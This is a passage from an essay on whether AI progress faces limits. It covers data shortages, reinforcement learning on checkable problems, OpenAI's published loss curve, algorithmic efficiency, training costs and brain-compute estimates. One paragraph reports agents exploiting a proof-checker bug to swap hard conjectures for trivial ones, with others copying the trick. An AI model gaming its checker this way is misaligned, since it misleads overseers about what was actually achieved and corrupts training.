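### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it does not require anyone to have written the answer down. A developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a programming task with a set of tests, and has it make many attempts. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The attempts are new data, and the checker removes many of the errors that would otherwise build up from one generation to the next. AlphaZero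 learned chess in a similar way, with the rules of the game as its checker.

Developers with a reliable way to check a model's answers can use more compute to generate more training data. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have trained models on millions of these self-generated chains of reasoning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that simulations and this kind of training could make the data shortage "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". That seems right for mathematics, programming and games, where the approach has produced large gains in ability.

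A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves, so it needs harder ones as it improves. In his mid-2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue wrote that developers were quickly running out of hard tasks and that human experts were already writing a large fraction of the new ones. He estimated total spending on data from outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expected it to pass $100 billion by 2030.

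Checkers can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Training on the checker's verdicts would have rewarded the cheating.

### What a child hears

People learn from far less language than models do. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

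The comparison with a 13-year-old is not quite fair, since a leading language model knows more law, chemistry and programming than any 13-year-old. But models still need more data than people to learn the same thing. DePue estimates that a model needs the equivalent of hundreds of textbooks to learn a new topic that a person can learn from one.

Pessimists take this as a sign that present methods are extremely wasteful and will run out of text before they reach human ability in many fields. Optimists take it as proof that a much more efficient learner can exist. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that a shortage would slow developers only until they invented better methods. Both readings can be true, because the human example shows that better methods are possible but not how long they will take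 to find. DePue, who is otherwise optimistic, calls fundamental progress on data efficiency slow and highly unpredictable.

One objection is that children take in much more data than the words they hear. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which is a guess, the child has taken in over 100 terabytes through the eyes, more than the roughly 60 terabytes of text used to train Kimi K2. Yet children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so visual data cannot explain how children learn from so few words.

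A stronger objection is that evolution supplied the missing data. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection shaped brains that are ready to learn about objects, people and language, while a network with random parameters starts with none of that preparation. On this view, training has to provide what humans get from both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is between a child and an already trained model learning something new.

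But evolution had to pass on its results through the genome, which, as Cherniak pointed out, is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, and Kimi K2's training text is some 80,000 times larger. The genome could still contain a very good way of learning, along with the kind of built-in assumptions that Geman and colleagues thought machines would need. The objection is a good reason to expect such a design to be hard to find, because evolution took so long to produce it, but an ordinary computer could store a design that fits into 750 megabytes.

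### Skills without records or cheap checks

Models are very good at programming, which has plentiful examples and automatic tests. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an online essay, attributes most of the progress in mathematics to better data as well. Alibaba's researchers, for example, collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text for one of their models. The essay grants that larger models explain part of the improvement.

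Much skilled work leaves no such record. The way an accountant handles an odd case, or a factory keeps an old machine running, may exist only in people's heads or in a company's private files. DePue thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if developers had comparable data. Nobody has tested this, but if he is right, the obstacle is the cost of recording what people do. Companies can pay that cost one occupation at a time, though some will refuse to share the knowledge that gives them an advantage.

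Other skills have plenty of examples but no easy way to tell good work from bad. Bengio and colleagues list creative writing, strategic planning and the generation of scientific hypotheses as examples. A model can write a thousand business plans in an hour, but finding out which ones work would require starting the businesses and waiting years for the results. Researchers are trying to train separate models as judges, which could help where work is easier to judge than to produce. Bengio and colleagues described this approach as largely theoretical in February 2026.

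Experimental science is even slower when the answer is not yet in any record. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a cell culture needs time to grow, and Genewein and colleagues point out that faster computers do not shorten a chemical reaction. Simulation helps only where people already understand the system well enough to simulate it.

The shortage of data is most serious for skills such as management and experimental biology, because more compute does not produce the missing feedback. People learn these skills from little feedback. A manager may see the results of only a few dozen major decisions in a career, and a biologist the results of a few thousand experiments. That much experience can therefore be enough to reach human-level skill, but today's training methods usually need far more.

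## What has offset diminishing returns since 2023

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers doubted it was reliably better at programming. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that spring, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". A month later he told a conference that pretraining in its present form would end because there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" in response to the reports.

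OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost far more to use than GPT-4o, and many users could hardly tell the two apart. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students, and GPT-4.5, which was trained at a larger scale, solved 37 percent. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 87 percent.

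Overall AI progress sped up in the period when critics said it had stalled. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI has also dated the faster trend to early 2024, which Todd calls ironic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, given what people were then saying about pretraining.

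Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found that three had shifted to a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, based on a set of coding tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been training for that setup, which may explain the result. If so, the other three measures partly reflect what developers chose to train for and may overstate how much faster AI improved at everything else.

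### OpenAI's loss curve

For two years, people arguing about pretraining relied on rumor because the leading companies kept their losses secret. Then, on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Each loss was measured after pretraining and before any later training.

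The test is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, which the company keeps out of its training data. Public text is a poor test because copies leak into training sets, and a model can then score well from memory. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that the model's team called the internal codebase their best test of this kind, and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

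To make losses easier to picture, the table below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric average) that a model gave to the right next token. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the GPT-3.5 and 0.76 figures. The last row is the range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities", as quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

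| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token | Reached by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models that began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki's next range |

Between GPT-4 and models that could do original mathematics, the typical probability rose by seven percentage points. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from that number beforehand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on that scale. Pachocki does not know what to expect in the next range either.

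The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken OpenAI over three years at the old rate, compared with about five months at the new one.

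The slow stretch largely confirms what people were saying in 2024. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar losses, even though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's pretraining had plateaued in the sense that the company kept releasing base models (models that have only been pretrained) of about the same quality.

More compute could still have helped. GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of those years, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026 during the fast stretch. OpenAI used each whole number in a GPT name to mark a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 suggests about a tenfold increase. The loss fell when OpenAI scaled up, but the company then went back to models that were cheaper to run and improved them by other means.

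Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw the curve as confirming his long-held view that pretraining still works but is boring. He also wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That omission is important because a curve plotted against time mixes the returns to compute with how much compute the company decided to use, and only the returns bear on whether there is a limit.

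Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula in 2022 that allows a rough check. In it, reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. The irreducible loss for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table shows results for several values.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 73 times |

Compute for leading training runs grew fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. If the irreducible loss is no higher than about 0.62, the old scaling law would have given a company that kept pace with the field at least as much improvement as has occurred since GPT-4. This is only a sanity check, because the exponent comes from ordinary text rather than code. But it suggests that the total fall in loss is unremarkable and that its timing is odd, since there was almost no improvement for three years and then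 a great deal within months.

### Why the loss fell so suddenly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. One of his objections was that OpenAI tests on code, and recent models have trained on more code. Training on more code makes a model better at predicting code without making it more able in general.

Ivanov tested something close to this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses rose and fell closely together, and his conclusions hardly depended on which set he used. This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain much, though OpenAI may have changed its training mix more sharply than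 the developers of open models did.

Another possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, the loss per token is 1.2 when the tokenizer treats the word as one token but averages 0.6 when it splits the word in two, although the model predicts the word equally well. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. An uncorrected change would therefore have made GPT-4o look worse than it was and hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not produce a sudden improvement in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the result is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

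A simpler explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, which was widely known in the industry. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The bend in METR's chart comes at almost the same time. OpenAI could then apply its repaired methods to a large stock of computers that it had not been using to full effect. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for another very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

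On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up to where steady scaling would have taken it, which fits the rough check above. If so, the steep line will end once OpenAI has caught up.

On December 4, within two weeks of the release of OpenAI's curve, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to the loss. The shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, with some caution, but their levels can't, because each company tests on its own code and, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR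 says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

This is roughly what we would expect if delayed work explains most of OpenAI's sudden drop. OpenAI's troubles did not cause the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, but AI systems that help with AI research could account for some of it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks such help had about doubled the speed of research by November.

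### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan had a more basic reservation, that the loss may not track capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds o3, a later reasoning model with roughly the same loss and a score of 149. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress that a chart of the loss would not show.

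Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The published losses were measured on the base model before this stage, so they don't include the gain. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model its knowledge and the later stages as helping it use that knowledge. A base model may fail at a hard problem even when it has everything it needs to solve it, because it starts writing an answer immediately and never checks its steps.

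In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The loss dropped sharply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index started rising faster at the same time. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on December 5. According to Techkoll, they said that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to write out more reasoning. Progress in either can raise test scores. OpenAI's models improved mainly at using extra tokens for a while and then mainly at prediction, so the scores could rise steadily even though each ability improved in bursts.

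METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its full reports. A more mundane possibility is that the indexes measure improvements poorly near the top of their range, as any exam does when scores approach 100 percent.

Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. The formula fitted well, and it implies that scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent) would have happened with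 no improvement in the base model's loss.

Ivanov isn't sure that the figure carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, someone who stopped improving pretraining in January 2025 would have lost roughly half of the progress that followed, so both sides of the 2024 argument were about half right. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI better than human AI researchers. Nobody has tested this, because no leading developer has stopped improving its base models.

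### The returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute, both in training and when the model worked on each problem.

The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers started by spending so little on it. Suppose it takes 1 percent of a training budget. Multiplying that by ten adds only 9 percent to the total bill. The next tenfold increase adds 90 percent of the original budget, and the one after that adds 900 percent. A developer can make the first two increases in a year or so. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

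In 2025 a commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the acceleration in the length of tasks that models can complete would be brief. The commenter thought Grok 4 had almost reached the point where reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining. If the acceleration ended there, it would put models less than a year ahead of the long-term trend.

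On the broader measure, the faster progress has lasted longer than that. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. But pretraining also improved in 2026, at least at OpenAI, and this may have sustained the rate just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning were ending, since the index cannot separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

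In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled. If the second acceleration had built on the first, the frontier would now be advancing at four times its original rate. It isn't, which supports the idea of a single step up in speed that each company made at a different time. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had earlier, and not because of AI help with programming, which is the usual explanation.

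A model that writes ten times as much reasoning before answering costs about ten times as much per query, so longer reasoning would have been too expensive for most uses if the cost per token had not fallen.

### The falling price of a given ability

Both the cost of each token and the size of model needed for a given task have fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75 percent accuracy fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

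Such a fall in price can offset logarithmic returns. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in reasoning, and the same reasoning costs a thirteenth as much each year, then a customer with a fixed budget gains slightly more than that amount of accuracy every year, even though each further gain still takes ten times as much reasoning.

The estimate covers the price of abilities that models already have, not the cost of training a model better than any before it. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and part from small models that learn from the output of large ones, which someone must first build. Developers also aim for high scores on well-known tests, so the price of a given test score probably falls faster than the price of a given amount of useful work.

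For training, the relevant measure is how much less compute a newer method needs to produce a model of the same quality. To study this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected publicly known recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

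From 2019 to 2025, better training text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The 2019 text collection held only about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers could start from the whole web and use a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

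Patel and Han think the main contribution of six years of research on model design was to make large amounts of compute usable, and they warn against the obvious reading that the research achieved very little. As a training run grows, updates to the parameters can become so large that they wreck the network, memory runs out, and communication between chips slows everything down. Much of the research went into removing such obstacles, which don't arise in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP. They compare the models of 2019 to sailboats and today's to container ships, which aren't necessarily faster but can carry vastly more. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for a large model, which has room to absorb mediocre text along with the good.

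### A few ideas, if someone can afford them

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The team included Neil Thompson, whose 2021 paper had warned that deep learning was becoming unaffordable. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

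Researchers removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other published improvements covered in a survey multiplied that gain by less than ten. The total was therefore under 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The team trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced after 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformers' loss fell faster than the LSTMs' as compute grew, so their advantage kept widening.

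An example with invented exponents shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.10 under the old method and −0.15 under the new one, and the two losses are equal at one unit of compute.

1. With 100 units, the new method does as well as the old one would with 1,000, so it is 10 times as efficient.
2. With 100 million units, it does as well as the old one would with a trillion, so it is 10,000 times as efficient.

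Some new methods bring much larger gains when more compute is available. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain when they included such scale-dependent effects. Most of it came from the switch to transformers. The other large scale-dependent contribution was Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training text. Together, the two made up more than nine-tenths of the gain at the largest scale the researchers considered.

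The hope of AI's founders for a few good ideas looks better than it did in the 1980s. One network design, one correction to the balance between model size and data, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers account for a surprising share of the progress since 2017. The founders underestimated how much compute such ideas would need. The Dartmouth proposal stated that machine capacity was not the major obstacle. On any machine the founders could have imagined using, a transformer would have been no better than its rivals, so they would have had no reason to prefer it. The experiments that showed its value required more compute than those machines had.

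McCarthy asked in 1977 for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion, or about $36 billion in today's money. In 2026 the largest cloud companies were on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds, about eight times the project's inflation-adjusted cost.

### How long the spending can grow

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading language model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while compute has grown fivefold a year. The difference, about 1.4-fold a year, comes from chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. The rest comes from using more chips and running them for longer. The largest AI data centers now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI thinks these trends can continue through 2030.

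Even a very profitable company can't keep multiplying its training budget indefinitely. If costs grew about 3.5-fold a year, a run that cost $500 million in mid-2025, about what Epoch AI has estimated for Grok 4, would have a successor costing $260 billion in mid-2030 and over $3 trillion in mid-2032.

Lenders might stop sooner. In late November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. A fall in confidence at any point in the circle can then cut off spending at the others. The Bank added that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

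If budgets level off, all further gains have to come from better methods and cheaper chips. Lu's *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* makes this point. Under the 2022 formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or the same compute used 90 times as efficiently. The table shows how long that takes if better methods keep raising efficiency 1.9-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han found for small models.

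| What keeps improving | Combined growth a year | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, chips and methods | 9.4-fold | 2.0 years |
| Budgets and chips | 5-fold | 2.8 years |
| Chips and methods | 2.7-fold | 4.6 years |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 13 years |

If budgets stayed constant, progress in pretraining would slow by more than half but wouldn't stop. It would nearly stop only if researchers also ran out of better methods.

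Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from better text, and nobody is producing another internet's worth of text to select from. They say that if text written by models is a poor substitute, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. The accounting by Gundlach and colleagues suggests another problem. If the most valuable ideas help only as compute grows, new ideas would become less valuable once compute budgets levelled off, and the 1.9-fold figure in the third row would shrink. Davidson mentions this as a reason research might slow when compute stops growing, but he also cites METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks, which counts against the idea.

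Thirteen years of progress came from a few very large improvements, which are little evidence for forecasting the next one. The transformer arrived in 2017, the corrected balance between model size and training data in 2022, and large-scale reasoning in 2024. A steady yearly rate is an average over those jumps. A forecaster who extended a trend line in early 2024 would have missed reinforcement learning, and so would someone who heard only Sutskever's remark that pretraining was finished. He also said that everyone was looking for the next thing, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier.

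Companies may also slow down on purpose. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki wants developers to agree not to train models past certain loss levels until they can monitor them better. Kaplan replied that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that freezing the loss would slow progress by at most about half. If companies adopt such limits, published loss curves will flatten again for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns.

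## Whether the limits rule out human-level AI

A human brain does human-level intellectual work on about 20 watts, so no law of physics or computation can forbid such work. The worst-case results about search and learning apply to brains as well as to computers, and they don't prevent people from reaching that level. The argument extends to AI only if a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does that matters for its performance.

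### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many operations a second would be enough to match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he consulted more than 30 experts. The method he trusted most counts the signals that pass between nerve cells:

1. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses.
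2. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modeling the effect of one signal takes somewhere between 1 and 100 operations, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

Carlsmith assumed that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as slow-acting chemicals, add little to the total, though not all of the experts he consulted agreed.

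As a check, he started from an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP a second to classify ten images a second, roughly as fast as people can. He guessed what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match human vision. Scaling up to the whole brain gave 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP a second, though he called some of his inputs "very made-up". Neural-network models of the retina gave higher estimates, between 10^16 and 10^20, and one very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21.

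Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. Moravec's older figure of 100 million MIPS, about 10^14 instructions a second, falls inside Carlsmith's main range. Carlsmith compared his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

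Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on up to 700 watts. The table converts Carlsmith's figures into the equivalent number of H100s running at full speed. The last column compares 20 years of brain activity, enough to reach adulthood, with the 5×10^26 FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4.

| FLOP a second | H100 chips | Power | 20 years' operation, relative to training Grok 4 |
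|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 watts | 1/80,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts | 1/800 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kilowatts | 1/8 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 700 megawatts | 1,300 times |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip matches the raw speed of a brain and uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Even the computing described in the last row needs no more power than the largest AI data centers now draw.

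A computer needs enough memory as well as speed, however. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Even at one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

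### How far off the physical limits are

Under Landauer's principle, the best-known physical limit on computing, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature the minimum is about 3×10^−21 joules, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. If every ordinary operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations it could do each second. Carlsmith puts the limit nearer 10^19 for the multiplying circuits that engineers use.

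An H100 performs about 1.4×10^12 operations per joule. The Landauer limit, assuming each operation erases one bit, would allow 250 million times as many. *If Anyone Builds It* says the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would match the brain's efficiency about 11 years after the H100, using Carlsmith's central estimate, and reach the limit after about 57 years. The limit is also not absolute, because in theory a computer can carry out any calculation while erasing very few bits.

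Genewein and colleagues list other limits, such as the speed of light and the maximum information that a region of given size and energy can hold. These limits also apply to the brain, so none of them can keep AI below human level.

### What the brain does not prove

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not how to build it or what resources that would take. Similarly, the Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, but nobody has built a fusion power station. Rodney Brooks used controlled fusion, which he said had been forty years away for over sixty years, as one of his reasons for expecting human-level AI to take hundreds of years. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of pessimistic arguments by the research group AI Impacts, quotes this argument.

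Training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The table's last column suggests that a human upbringing takes little computation by comparison, but a newborn's brain is the product of evolution. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, put the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP. That is 200 trillion times Grok 4's training run, and nobody could pay for it with foreseeable technology. Engineers can look for a good design directly instead of repeating evolution's blind search, but how much of the search they can skip is unknown. Estimates based on the brain therefore put the computation needed for human-level AI anywhere from a fraction of one existing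 training run to an amount nobody could afford.

### Whether brains do something computers cannot

The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, no amount of ordinary computing would be enough for human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues call the opposite view, that a computer can simulate any finite physical process, widely accepted but "not entirely undisputed". Nobody has found a process in the brain that requires Penrose's new physics. If somebody did, engineers could try to build machines that use the same physics.

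Other philosophers accept that a computer could imitate intelligent behavior but deny that it would really understand or experience anything. That would matter a great deal morally, but a system that does all the work of a human expert is human-level AI in the sense used here, whatever it experiences. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats disagreement about non-biological intelligence as philosophical rather than technical. This is right about experience, but people can test a machine's performance by giving it the work and seeing whether it succeeds.

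Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind makes an argument that does concern performance. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because something that experiences the world must first turn it into symbols. Present models receive concepts such as force and causation ready-made in human text. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, illustrate the worry with an imagined modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

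That may well be true, but no person of that era could have done it either. Genewein and colleagues point out that developing today's concepts took a whole society thousands of years. The comparison should be with one scientist, who works mostly with inherited concepts and occasionally adds a new one. They also suggest that learning by interaction might remove the barrier. If so, the barrier is a limit on present training methods.

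The remaining objection is that intelligence needs a body and a life in the world. Ilya Sutskever gave some suggestive evidence in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever interprets this to mean that people use emotions to judge how well they are doing long before the final result is in, and that evolution built this in.

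A program that has only read text may lack such a sense, but nothing prevents engineers from training one, and Sutskever expects them to. Machines can also have bodies, and people seem to need surprisingly little bodily control. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan could move little more than his head and eyes from birth, and he won a major British book prize in the 1980s. He still had senses and a family who talked to him, so his case counts only against the strongest form of the objection.

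### The claim that present methods are not enough

Most researchers who doubt that AI companies are on course for human-level AI accept that it is possible, but deny that scaling up present methods can achieve it. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce human-level AI. The survey drew 475 responses, about two-thirds from academics. It shows how common the doubt was, but "current AI approaches" is vague. Some respondents may have had only larger pretraining runs in mind, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months before the survey's publication.

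Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He also describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

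Sutskever points out that evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but not why they learn mathematics and programming so well, since their ancestors did neither. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

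He thinks continual learning is part of what is missing. A new employee becomes more useful over months, but a released model's parameters stay fixed, so it keeps what it learns on the job only in notes or in the text still in its context window. Developers can train the model further, but a network that learns new material tends to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

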